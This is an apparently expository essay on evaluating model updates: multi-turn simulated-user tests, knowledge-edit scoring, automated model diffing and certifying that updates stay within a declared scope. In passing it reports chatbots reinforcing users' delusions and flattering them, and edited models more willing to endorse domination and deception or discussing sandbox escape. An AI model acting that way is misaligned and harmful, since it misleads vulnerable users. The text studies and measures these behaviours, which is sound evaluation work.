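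A simulated user can respond to the chatbot, which makes the conversation more realistic but adds another model whose behaviour affects the result. Kirgis and colleagues told Kimi K2 to play a trusting "seeker" who lets the chatbot lead them into delusions. The result may depend on which character the simulated user plays. *AI Induced Psychosis* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly with the seeker but quite well with the characters in the paper's own tests.

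Simulated users can also behave in ways no person would. One kept chatting with ChatGPT-5 while reporting that it had called a crisis line, ridden in an ambulance and arrived at a hospital.

A tester should therefore simulate several kinds of user and keep the simulator's version, instructions and settings the same for both models. If the simulator is a copy of the model under test, it should be a copy of the unmodified model, as in the experiment by Herbster and colleagues. Otherwise the modification changes both sides of the conversation, and the tester can't tell which side caused a difference.

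### Sharing one history or letting histories diverge

The second choice is whether both models continue the same conversation. In a replay, the tester records a conversation with the original model and asks the modified model for a reply at each turn. The tester scores that reply, discards it, and continues with the recorded one. This is teacher forcing with whole replies instead of tokens, so it doesn't measure how the modified model's earlier replies affect its later ones.

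Letting each model continue its own conversation shows the total effect of the modification, including any changes that compound from turn to turn. But by turn 10 the two models may be answering quite different messages, so a difference in their replies could come from the models or from the conversations.

Testers can separate the two by also swapping the histories. Suppose they measure how often the reply at turn 10 flatters the user (these figures are invented):

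| | History from the original | History from the modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 10% | 18% |
| Modified model replies | 13% | 25% |

A replay would show flattery rising by only 3 points, from 10% to 13%, while free conversations would show the full 15-point increase. The original model flatters 8 points more often when it continues the modified model's conversations, so much of the effect comes from what has already been said. The remaining 4 points arise because the modified model reacts more strongly than the original to a flattering history.

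*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) uses a similar design for steering. Llama-3.1-8B takes part in conversations with steering on throughout, off throughout, switched on partway or switched off partway. This tests whether an effect outlasts the steering that caused it. To test whether the text alone carries the effect, the tester also has to rebuild the KV cache after switching steering off, because the existing cache was partly computed with steering on.

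To test a whole product, recorded conversations have to be replayed through the product itself, including the pauses. A replay that sends the complete history straight to the model would have missed the Claude Code bug, because the fault was in the software that chose which parts of the history to send.

### Scores by turn

An average over the whole conversation can hide a difference in timing. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 scored almost the same for suggesting outside help, 0.81 and 0.85 per turn. But ChatGPT-4o suggested it most at turn 4 and less and less afterwards, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it more towards the end, when the simulated user had usually gone further into the delusion. Their scores for reinforcing delusions were close for the first few turns and far apart in the second half, so a five-turn test could have missed the difference.

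Testing 8 behaviours at each of 20 turns means 160 comparisons, enough to produce several false alarms. It is better to choose a few summaries in advance, such as the average over the first three turns, the average over the last three, and the change between them.

The scores also have to be reliable enough to show a trend. The two research assistants' scores for the same turn had a correlation of 0.41 across all eight behaviours but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so a turn-by-turn curve for that behaviour would mean little. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes measuring part of this noise by having the judge model score the same material repeatedly.

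### How many conversations a test needs

Like answers to the same prompt, replies in the same conversation tend to fail together. If C conversations have T turns each, and two replies from the same conversation have an average correlation of ρ, the replies are worth about

C · T / (1 + (T − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. For 14 conversations of 20 turns with a correlation of 0.5, that is 280 / 10.5, or about 27. Treating all 280 replies as independent would make the confidence interval less than a third of its proper width.

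The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per conversation and do the statistics on those scores, as Kirgis and colleagues did for their intervals. If both models start from the same openings, the tester can run each opening several times with each model, average the scores, and compare the models opening by opening. A second set of conversations with the original model gives the noise floor.

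An equivalence test then needs far more conversations than most studies have. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5's average score for escalating the emotional tone or the story was 0.28 per turn, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. Suppose a new version may score at most 0.1 higher, and that its true average and its spread are unchanged. For an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs

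( (1.645 + 0.842) · √2 · 0.44 / 0.1 )²

or about 240 conversations with each version, unless pairing by opening removes much of the variation. With 20 turns each, someone working by hand as the research assistants did would have to copy about 9,600 messages per version. The API would make this easy to automate, but ChatGPT-4o's results show that the API can be a poor substitute for the product. The company that makes the product is in a better position, because it can automate conversations with the same version that its customers use.

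## Edited facts and the search for unlisted side effects

A change to one fact should be easier to test than an update to a whole product, because the developer can write down exactly what should be different afterwards. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used ROME, a weight-editing method, to make one such change to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They made the model answer "Tirana", the capital of Albania, when asked where Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, lived when he died. The new answer is false, as answers in editing benchmarks often are, so the model is unlikely to have learned it in training.

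### Four scores for one edit

Researchers usually check an edit for reliability, generalization and locality, the terms Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. Reliability is success on the edited question, and generalization is success on paraphrases of it. Locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Many studies also test portability, which is whether the model can reason from the new fact, for example by naming the country where Seyler died.

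| Test of the Seyler edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 50% | 100% |
| Question that follows from the new fact | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated facts unchanged | – | 100% |

The edit passes all three of the usual checks. The model answers "Tirana" when asked, but it can't use the new fact to answer a further question.

A locality score can be based on very little evidence. In QAEdit, a benchmark of edits, the entry about the husband of the photographer Grete Stern tests locality with a single question, about when London's clock tower was built. Measuring how much an edit affects responses to ordinary requests requires a much broader sample of them and a scope declared in advance.

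Testing with paraphrases can also miss side effects, because the new answer is correct for all of them. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models tend to give the new answer even when the prompt contains a negation. In Seyler's case, that would mean completing "Abel Seyler did not die in" with "Tirana".

### Damage outside the test questions

By 2024, researchers had found that edits could pass these checks and still harm the model. Gu and colleagues tested edited models on eight ordinary tasks, including mathematics, summarizing and dialogue. A single edit with a method called KN reduced a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's scores to nearly zero on all eight. With ROME, the scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to edits that change the weights more than necessary. When they kept only the largest relative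 weight changes and set the rest to zero, the damage shrank and the edits kept over 94% of their success.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most editing methods preserved the general abilities of Llama-2-7B for fewer than 20 edits, though PMET preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

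These results show why a tester needs to measure more than locality. A handful of short factual questions is unlikely to reveal that a model has lost the ability to do arithmetic. The results don't show that every edit does harm, because the models were small and the methods differed widely.

### When the test supplies the answer

The success scores also had a problem. Before the edit, the model scored 50% on the Seyler question, although it had no reason to answer "Tirana". The likely cause is teacher forcing. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits the answer into "Tir" and "ana". The model predicts the first token, then the test adds "Tir" to the text regardless of that prediction, and the model predicts the second token. A model that would have written "Hamburg" gets the first token wrong but can easily predict "ana" after "Tir", so it scores 50%.

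Teacher forcing is useful for comparing two models token by token, but here the fixed text contains the answer the test is checking for. The test also stops at the length of the expected answer, so it doesn't measure anything the model would have written next.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers that Llama-2-7b-chat had given, then let the edited models write freely. The average success rate was 38.5%, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%. The gap came mainly from the test conditions rather than the questions. On ZsRE, an older benchmark that earlier studies had used, the average over three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when only the test conditions changed.

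They also changed the conditions one by one, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 edits. The table follows ROME, a form of fine-tuning called FT-M, and WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test conditions | ROME | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with answer tokens supplied | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
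| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Judge model marks the answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Answer runs to a natural stopping point | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

Giving the model the answer's tokens during testing inflated ROME's score by 8 points, and cutting its output off at the length of the correct answer inflated it by 23. Both methods require the correct answer, which isn't available in real use. Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One wrote the intended answer, "April 1st", but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

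The scoring in the last row is somewhat harsh. The judge is told to count a repeated answer as wrong, so a model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times fails, though a user would still learn who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Models without instruction training often keep writing after they answer, whether or not they have been edited. A fairer comparison would also count how often the original model does this after a correct answer.

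Free writing also exposed more side effects. On QAEdit, it lowered ROME's locality on Llama-3-8B from 98% to 92%, and FT-M's from 92% to 61%. After 1,000 consecutive edits, success averaged 9% and locality 21% across methods and models. One method, GRACE, kept perfect locality but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. An edit that does nothing also has perfect locality, so locality scores are of little use without success rates.

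Some later papers have changed their tests accordingly. *EtCon* (2025) lets edited models finish their answers and has a judge model grade them, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports locality under both teacher forcing and free generation.

### Searching without a list

All of these tests look for changes that somebody thought of in advance, as does a fixed list of behaviours like the one used for steering vectors. Pope and colleagues use language models to search for the others:

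1. They group prompts by subject and have the original and the modified model answer the same ones, with the same sampling settings.
2. For each subject, they show 20 answers from each model to a proposer model, GPT-5, and ask it to describe how the content differs in at most 100 words.
3. They give the description to a judge model, a cheaper Qwen model, together with a new prompt and one model's answer to it. The judge doesn't know which model wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original.
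4. They test whether the original's answers get higher ratings than the modified model's, and correct for the number of descriptions.

Each description gets an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the modified model, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The prompts came from three existing collections: statements about values and personality in 135 categories, unfinished sentences from Wikipedia in 50 groups, and questions that invite common misconceptions in 15 groups. That makes 200 descriptions for each comparison, at about 10 cents each.

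### Why a proposal needs new answers

When asked for a difference, a proposer will nearly always name one, even if the models are identical. Suppose that 100 unrelated traits, such as mentioning religion or giving a personal anecdote, each appear in 20% of both models' answers. In a sample of 20 answers from each model, about 7 of these traits will differ by at least 5 answers by chance. The proposer reads the samples and picks out these traits. Testing its description on the same answers would always confirm it, because the proposer based the description on the gap in those answers.

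A gap that arose by chance usually disappears in new answers. Pope and colleagues keep all the answers to a prompt in the same half of the data, because a model's answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If they were divided between the halves, the new data wouldn't be independent of the old.

With 135 descriptions, a few would pass by chance even on new answers, so Pope and colleagues also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as Ong and colleagues did for their matrix of steering effects. If only one description matches a real difference, it needs a p-value below 0.05/135, or about 0.0004.

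### Planted personas and a null check

To test whether the search works, Pope and colleagues planted known changes. They instructed a Gemini model to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as being Buddhist or wanting power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran this comparison four times for each of 36 traits, using prompts about the other 35 traits.

In each of the 144 runs, at least one description included the planted trait, and on average 65% of the subjects produced such a description. The rate ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, a view Gemini probably tended to avoid expressing.

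Requiring only one match among 35 subjects is a lenient test, because the model that judged matches makes mistakes. Its judgments matched those of two human raters on 77% and 83% of a sample, and the raters agreed with each other on 77%. The share of subjects with a match is therefore more informative than the fact that every planted change was found. The planted changes were also very large, with an average AUC of 0.94, so finding them doesn't show that the search would find a subtle side effect.

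Pope and colleagues cite, as evidence that the search doesn't invent differences, its results on a Llama-2-7B model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. On the prompts about values and personality, none of the 135 descriptions passed in any of three runs. This result is reassuring, but the fine-tuned model was not identical to the original, so the search may have missed real differences. A cleaner check would compare two batches of answers from the original model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents a method for comparing models' internal activations, includes a similar null test on two identical copies of a Llama model.

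### What the edited model wrote about

The Seyler edit was one of ten that Pope and colleagues made to the same model. They compared this model with its original, and also studied the Harry Potter model and a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs:

| Change | Values and personality (of 135) | Unfinished sentences (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
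|---|---|---|---|
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |

The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. In one group of prompts about entertainers, the original mostly listed their films and television roles, while the edited model described them as exiles, prisoners and victims of assassination. This description of the difference had an AUC of 0.88 on new prompts from the same group but 0.56 on other groups, so this form of drift was mostly limited to that group. The edited model also tended to turn open questions into questionnaires with rating scales.

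The standard locality check had given some warning, averaging 80% over the ten edits, though it was 100% for Seyler. But it doesn't measure what the model writes about instead. A conventional personality test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed an average change of only 0.015.

Pope and colleagues link the drift to edits such as the one that placed Seyler in Tirana. That is plausible, but other edits could also be responsible, since one set another man's death in Tajikistan and another concerned a Soviet missile. To find the cause, a tester could apply each edit alone, or repeat the Seyler edit with Lisbon in place of Tirana and check whether the drift shifts toward Portugal.

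The evidence is weaker for the claim that the edits also made the model more willing to endorse domination and deception. A description of how the model discussed escaping from a sandbox had an AUC of 0.58 on that subject and 0.49, no better than guessing, on the others. The broad themes come from a summary that GPT-5 wrote afterwards, and nobody tested them separately.

Even a description that passes can contain errors, since the judge may recognise the model from a single clause. One description of the Harry Potter model lists as a mistake that it called DiNardo a cardinal instead of an archbishop, but Daniel DiNardo of Houston has held both titles. The description's main finding, that the model more often left sentences incomplete or filled them with vague or false statements, is still believable. The effect was mild, with no AUC above 0.644, and none of the descriptions mentioned Harry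 Potter.

The distilled model stayed on topic, called itself an AI and rejected harmful ideas more consistently than the original model did. Pope and colleagues suggest that these behaviors came from DeepSeek's training on human feedback. A simpler explanation is that the original had no instruction training, so almost any assistant training might have had a similar effect.

The counts in the table depend partly on the number of answers and the choice of judge, so they don't measure how much each model changed. Pope and colleagues used 120 new answers per description for distillation, 200 for the edits and 400 for unlearning, and more answers make smaller differences detectable. For the factual edits, replacing the Qwen judge with a Gemini model cut the average number of passing descriptions per prompt collection from 29 to 14.

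### Comparing pairs of answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compare two other ways to search. The simpler one has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and writes one description for each group. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into more interpretable features. It passes both models' answers through a third model and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

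Both searches used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and 500 others for testing. Kempf and colleagues report two numbers for each description. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour, and accuracy is how often the judge then attributes it to the expected model. Earlier work had combined them into one score:

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Two behaviours can both score 0.1 even though a safety tester would treat them very differently. One might appear on 10% of prompts and always identify the right model, while the other appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time.

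The two searches had similar accuracy and frequency. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice. The simpler search described it directly, with 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). Chance would produce 17 correct out of 17 about once in 131,000 attempts. The autoencoder search also proposed that the model promoted aggressive growth strategies, which was right on 14 of 17 prompts. Chance would produce at least 14 correct about once in 157 attempts, which is much weaker evidence when a method generates 40 descriptions.

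People can often check plain-language descriptions by counting. For example, both searches found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. Kempf and colleagues counted tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

### What an empty report can rule out

For an earlier study, some of the same researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that the user is a woman. Both searches missed this change because the 1,000 prompts did not expose it. The model did make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the prompts were likely to bring it out. Even when Kempf and colleagues generated 200 answers to each of those 57, the original and modified models made the assumption about equally often.

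It may help to choose prompts during the search instead of fixing them in advance. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* describes an agent that questions both models for up to ten turns and can report that it found no difference. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that comparing token probabilities can reveal changes even on text unrelated to the altered behaviour. However, when Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which two Gemini versions differed most, they found mainly differences in formatting.

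A search also depends on what the proposer notices. If the modified model does something new in 2% of its answers, a sample of 20 contains an example only a third of the time, and the proposer may dismiss a single example as an oddity. Finding rarer changes requires ways to amplify them. Pope and colleagues also cut answers off at 112 tokens and tested only single replies, so their search could not detect drift later in a long answer or conversation.

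Even when the proposer does describe a real change, the test may fail to confirm it. With N new answers, half from each model, the smallest AUC that the test will detect 80% of the time is about

0.5 + (z + 0.842) / √(3N)

where z is 3.37 for a single real difference among 135 descriptions. For the 400 answers in the unlearning study, this gives 0.62. Suppose that the modified model shows a new behaviour in some of its answers, that the judge always recognises it, and that the judge's other ratings are random. An AUC of 0.62 then means that the behaviour appears in 24% of the modified model's answers. At 10%, the test would detect it only about one time in twenty. Yet someone who knew what to count would find it in 20 of the modified model's 200 answers and none of the original's, which is overwhelming evidence.

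The zero for the Harry Potter model therefore doesn't rule out a side effect of that size. To learn what an empty report does rule out, a tester can replace a known share of the original's answers with answers from a visibly altered copy, run the whole search, and repeat this with smaller and smaller shares. If the search finds the change nine times out of ten at 20% but hardly ever at 5%, an empty report is good evidence against a change affecting 20% of answers on those prompts, but almost none against one affecting 5%. The planted change should also resemble the side effect the tester is worried about, because a persona that affects every sentence is much easier to notice than a few wrong dates.

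## Updates with a scope declared in advance

A search for unlisted side effects can find changes that nobody expected, but finding none rules out only fairly common ones. A developer who knows what an update is for can instead declare in advance which inputs it may affect, then count every changed decision on other inputs against the update. Usama and Qadir turned this idea into a statistical test in November 2026 and applied it to ordinary updates. Most updates failed until the researchers changed their training method.

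### Scope, leakage and containment

The declared scope is the set of inputs on which the developer says the model's decisions may change. The developer can define it with a rule, a written description that a judge model applies to each input, or a score and a cutoff.

In the main experiments, a decision is the option letter that a model prefers in a multiple-choice question. For one update, Usama and Qadir used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical exam questions, and they declared medical questions as the scope. Out of every 10,000 test queries, 1,840 were medical and 8,160 were not. The update changed about 407 decisions on the medical questions and 808 on the others. Two rates describe this result:

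- Leakage is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the decision changes, here 808 / 8,160, or 9.9%.
- Containment is the share of all changed decisions that fall inside the scope, here 407 / 1,215, or 33.5%.

A developer could get zero leakage by declaring that everything may change, so a leakage figure means little without the share of traffic that the scope covers (18.4% here).

A developer who defined the scope after training could draw it around whatever changed and report zero leakage, so the developer publishes a hash of the scope before training. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that doesn't reveal its contents. Altering the file would change the hash, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches the published hash. The hash needs a public date, and each update should have only one hash. Otherwise a developer could publish hashes of ten different scopes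 and later reveal the most flattering one.

### Why a limit on total change fails

It would be simpler to limit the share of all decisions that an update may change. If *m* is the share of traffic in scope, then

total change = *m* · (change rate in scope) + (1 − *m*) · leakage

The policy update from the first section taught Qwen to file science and technology news under business. Its changes in the news category alone make up 2.1% of all decisions (23.7% of 8.9%), so a 2% limit would reject the update even if it had no leakage. The medical update's changes within its declared scope would make up 4.1%.

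Raising the limit to 5% would let both intended changes through, but it would also allow an update that changed nothing in the news category and 5.4% of decisions everywhere else. The limit has to apply only to leakage. An equality test also counts intended changes against an update, and is stricter, since it rejects any update that changes the model's behavior at all.

### How the certificate works

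The operator takes a random stream of real inputs, discards those within the update's declared scope, and sends the rest to both models. For each input, the operator records whether the decision changed. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so the test can use unlabelled traffic.

The statistics resemble the bets that Richter and colleagues used to monitor a model's behaviour, but with the burden of proof reversed. The test assumes that leakage equals the tolerance, ε, and the bettor tries to make money from evidence that it is lower. Because the bettor doesn't know the true leakage, they spread a starting wealth of 1 evenly over every rate *q* from 0 to 1. An unchanged decision multiplies the stake on *q* by (1 − *q*) / (1 − ε), and a changed one multiplies it by *q* / ε. If leakage is ε, these bets are fair, so the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is again at most 1 in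 20, and the operator can stop as soon as the total reaches 20.

If no decision has changed after *t* inputs, adding up all the stakes gives

wealth = 1 / ( (*t* + 1) · (1 − ε)^*t* )

With a tolerance of 5%, the wealth is 0.34 after 59 inputs and 1.7 after 100. It first passes 20 after 158, when 159 × 0.95¹⁵⁸ is 0.048. At that point the operator can certify, with 95% confidence, that leakage is at most 5%. (When some decisions have changed, the observed leakage must also be below the tolerance, because the bets pay out for very high leakage too.)

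A test of fixed size needs only 59 unchanged inputs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is also just under 0.05. But the operator has to choose that number beforehand and check the results only once. If even one decision changes, the update fails, and the operator can't add more inputs and try again. In a simulation with a tolerance of 2%, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five inputs and stopped once it was good enough to certify the update. This procedure wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, compared with 0.05% for the betting method.

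Most of the gap between 59 and 158 comes from spreading the stakes over every possible rate, which lets the operator certify any tolerance the data support. Continuous monitoring accounts for only a small part. An operator who fixes the tolerance in advance can put half the stake on zero leakage and the rest on rates below the tolerance. With the stakes that Usama and Qadir chose, this version needs 68 unchanged inputs at a tolerance of 5%.

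Real updates usually have some leakage, which slows certification. In the simulation, an update with no leakage passed at 2% after a median of 455 inputs. With 1% leakage it took 2,340, and with 1.5% it took 10,350.

### Where the changes went

Usama and Qadir tested the method on 34,136 benchmark questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news, which stood in for a company's traffic. They kept 30% for use during training and audited the updates on the rest. The legal update used 2,000 questions about court rulings. The last column of the table gives the share of out-of-scope decisions that switched between right and wrong:

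| Update | In-scope decisions changed | Leakage | Containment | Out-of-scope accuracy (points) | Out-of-scope churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 | 7.7% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 | 7.4% |
| Qwen, policy | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 | 18.0% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 | 12.6% |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 | 11.8% |
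| Llama, policy | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 | 23.7% |

Across these updates and repeated runs, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were in scope. Numerical noise can't explain this, because rerunning the original models with different batches changed 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and 0.9% of Llama's, and nearly all of those were near-ties.

The changes from the medical and legal updates didn't show up in accuracy because gains and losses cancelled out, as they do in compressed models. The policy update's changes would have shown up, since accuracy dropped by more than ten points because of a flaw in the training data. The news questions always listed science and technology as option D and business as option C, so the model learned to prefer C on unrelated questions too. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 30.5%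 to 11.4% for Llama, which was still far above the noise.

The problem persisted in larger models. At 72 billion parameters, the medical update leaked about 7% and the policy update about 14%. Ten public fine-tunes by other developers changed between 6% and 14% of decisions, and one that adapted Llama to Russian changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

A description of the update barely helps predict where leakage will occur. A judge model that rated how well each input fitted the declared scope did about as well as chance at identifying which out-of-scope decisions would change. A short trial run of the training usually predicted these changes well. But a developer who used those predictions to draw a scope with 5% leakage would have to include 19% to 40% of all traffic in it, which is too much for a narrow update.

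### Leakage and KL divergence

The best predictor of leakage was the KL divergence between the original and modified models on out-of-scope inputs, measured on the option letters. Its rank correlation with leakage was 0.94 across 256 trained variants, from light LoRA updates to full fine-tuning and knowledge edits.

The earlier limit on token flips, which used total variation, has a counterpart for KL. If *g* is the difference between the original's two highest option probabilities, a decision can change only if

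KL ≥ *g*² / 2

A choice between options with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 can change with a divergence of 0.02 nats, while a choice between 0.9 and 0.1 needs at least 0.32 nats. The share of inputs where the divergence is large enough to change the choice is therefore an upper limit on leakage. In practice, this limit was never more than 4.6 times the actual leakage.

Average KL is less useful near the 5% pass mark, because variants with an average of 0.01 to 0.03 nats leaked anywhere from 1.4% to 5.2%. The limit based on *g* did better, and developers can calculate it before the audit. Of the 99 variants whose limit was below 10% on the data reserved for training, 93 leaked less than 5% in the audit. The limit is therefore a good way to choose which candidates to audit, although many of the 256 variants are versions of the same few updates, and other kinds of update may behave differently.

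### The remedies that failed

Usama and Qadir then tried the methods a developer would probably reach for first. The table shows how they did on the policy update. The intended change is the rise in the share of science and technology articles that the model files under business, in points:

| Training method | Qwen: intended change / leakage | Llama: intended change / leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 82.7 / 21.8% | 83.1 / 30.5% |
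| Least leakage among nine learning-rate and duration settings | 81.5 / 12.1% | 83.1 / 23.5% |
| Update applied at a quarter of its strength | 35.8 / 4.4% | 45.3 / 7.5% |
| Penalty on the size of the weight changes | 81.5 / 10.8% | 82.3 / 20.4% |
| Penalty on KL divergence over ordinary chat text | 83.9 / 19.8% | 84.6 / 30.0% |
| Anchoring (strong setting) | 82.3 / 1.1% | 83.5 / 2.0% |

Mixing the original model's answers to 1,000 other questions into Qwen's training data reduced leakage to 6.6%, lower than most of these but still too high for a 5% certificate.

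Penalizing divergence on the training prompts worked only by undoing the update. A weak penalty left about 4.5% leakage in Qwen and 7.5% in Llama. With a penalty ten times as strong, the models passed the test, but the intended change fell from about 83 points to 2.4 in Qwen and vanished in Llama. The training prompts are where the developer wants the model to change, so penalizing change there works against the update and does little to control behavior elsewhere.

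### Anchoring to the original's decisions

Anchoring applies the same kind of penalty to other prompts. At each training step, the developer takes a batch of unlabelled prompts, usually from outside the scope, and compares the original's next-token distribution with the current model's at the position of the answer letter. Training then minimizes

error on the new task + β · (average KL divergence on the other prompts)

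where β sets the strength of the anchor. Researchers had used similar penalties for years to limit churn and forgetting. The new result is that this one makes updates certifiable.

Anchoring reduced leakage three- to sevenfold for the medical and legal updates. For the policy update, the fairest comparison is with the version that had shuffled options. Compared with that version, anchoring reduced leakage from 7.9% to 1.8% in Qwen and from 11.4% to 2.8% in Llama. No ordinary LoRA update could be certified at 5%, but all six anchored ones passed after 200 to 1,750 out-of-scope inputs. After retraining with new random seeds, they passed again on 11,951 questions that Usama and Qadir had saved for a final check. Because a developer would release the best of four candidates, each had to meet a 98.75% confidence level, which raises the minimum number of unchanged inputs from 158 to 188.

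The anchor prompts must have the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect. Multiple-choice questions from unrelated datasets worked nearly as well as questions from the test pool, while ordinary chat text barely helped. Including in-scope questions did no harm. The training steps must also be small enough to keep the model close to the original. Full fine-tuning passed only at the lowest learning rate, and Mistral-7B failed in most audits whatever the settings.

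Anchoring can reduce the intended change. On 6,277 medical questions, the ordinary update improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, and the anchored versions by 1.5 to 2.2. Llama gained only about one point from the ordinary update and lost none of it with anchoring. The legal and policy updates passed an equivalence test (TOST) for keeping their gains, but the test allowed a loss of up to half the original gain. Qwen's legal update could have lost four of its eight points and still passed, though it lost about one.

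An update that does nothing would pass certification, just as it would score well on locality. Usama and Qadir could not distinguish the gains of three certified medical updates from zero on the final set of questions. A buyer should ask for evidence of the intended change along with the certificate.

### What an average over traffic hides

Leakage is an average over out-of-scope traffic, so an update can qualify for a 5% certificate even if it changes every decision on a kind of request that makes up 4% of that traffic. Something similar happened with knowledge edits.

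Usama and Qadir trained Qwen on 400 false facts, such as a wrong answer to a question about a particular person. Every training example rewarded an answer that the original model rated false, and the model learned to avoid the original's answers everywhere. It changed 98% of out-of-scope decisions, and its accuracy on them fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

Anchoring reduced overall leakage to 5.3%, but the model still changed 89% of its decisions on neighbouring facts (questions about other subjects with the same relation and answer options). The overall figure makes the edit look nearly local because these questions made up only 3.6% of the audit traffic. MEMIT, the weight-editing method, changed 3.9% of the same decisions.

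Locality scores for edits measure behaviour on such neighbours, but not on the rest of the traffic. A developer who cares about a particular group of inputs should declare it before training and certify it separately. This takes more data. If a group makes up 3.6% of traffic, an operator has to collect about 4,400 inputs to find 158 from that group.

### From option letters to open-ended chat

A model may choose one letter when a test reads its probabilities and another when it writes out its answer. Usama and Qadir therefore had the anchored models write out answers to 3,000 questions and compared the options they named. Between 1.6% and 3.4% of answers changed. Five of the six models passed at 5%, and all six passed with the version that fixes the tolerance in advance. The rates were close to those for letters, but in an earlier check the affected questions were mostly different, so a certificate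 for letters is a poor guide to which written answers will change.

The certificate is even less informative about other kinds of question. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked only 3.4% on multiple-choice questions and earned a 5% certificate. But the training changed the substance of 36% of its short answers to factual questions, whereas re-batching the original model changed 6%. Adding factual questions to the anchor prompts reduced the 36% to 12%.

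On open-ended chat, the test breaks down. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 real opening messages, generated up to 256 tokens of reply with greedy decoding, and asked a judge model whether each pair of differing replies had the same substance:

| Change from the original | Qwen: substance changed | Llama: substance changed |
|---|---|---|
| None, but different batches | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| Tiny random change to the weights | 23.2% | 27.6% |
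| Medical update, ordinary | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| Medical update, anchored | 24.3% | 31.9% |

Comparing the original model with itself gives a measured difference of 11% to 21%, so neither it nor any update can pass a 5% or even a 10% limit. The difference comes from the drift in long outputs described earlier, though some of it may be mistakes by the judge, whose ratings nobody checked against people's.

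Deterministic serving alone wouldn't make updates certifiable. The model with the tiny random change ran with exactly the same batches as the original, yet 23% to 28% of its replies differed in substance. Any update to the weights is likely to alter at least as many. Usama and Qadir suggest certifying only how much an update changes replies beyond the effect of such a random change, or reducing each reply to a decision, such as whether it recommends seeing a doctor. The second approach seems more useful to a customer because it specifies the kind of change that would matter.

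Even for letters, the noise floor of 0.4% to 1.2% puts certificates much below 1% out of reach without deterministic serving.

### Traffic, vague scopes and useful leakage

The certificate assumes that the audited inputs are independent random draws from the traffic the model will serve. If one customer sends 500 nearly identical requests, a run of 158 unchanged decisions might represent only a few distinct cases. Traffic also changes over time. If some out-of-scope requests become three times as common, the share of all traffic that leaks could triple too. Usama and Qadir drew their anchor prompts and audit questions from the same pool, which favours anchoring. When they anchored on some domains and audited others, seven of eight strongly anchored models still passed, but the study did not test real traffic from a later month.

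The inputs must also be independent of the update. A developer who retrains a model until it passes the same audit set is fitting the model to the test, even if none of the questions appear in the training data. Using fresh traffic for each audit avoids this.

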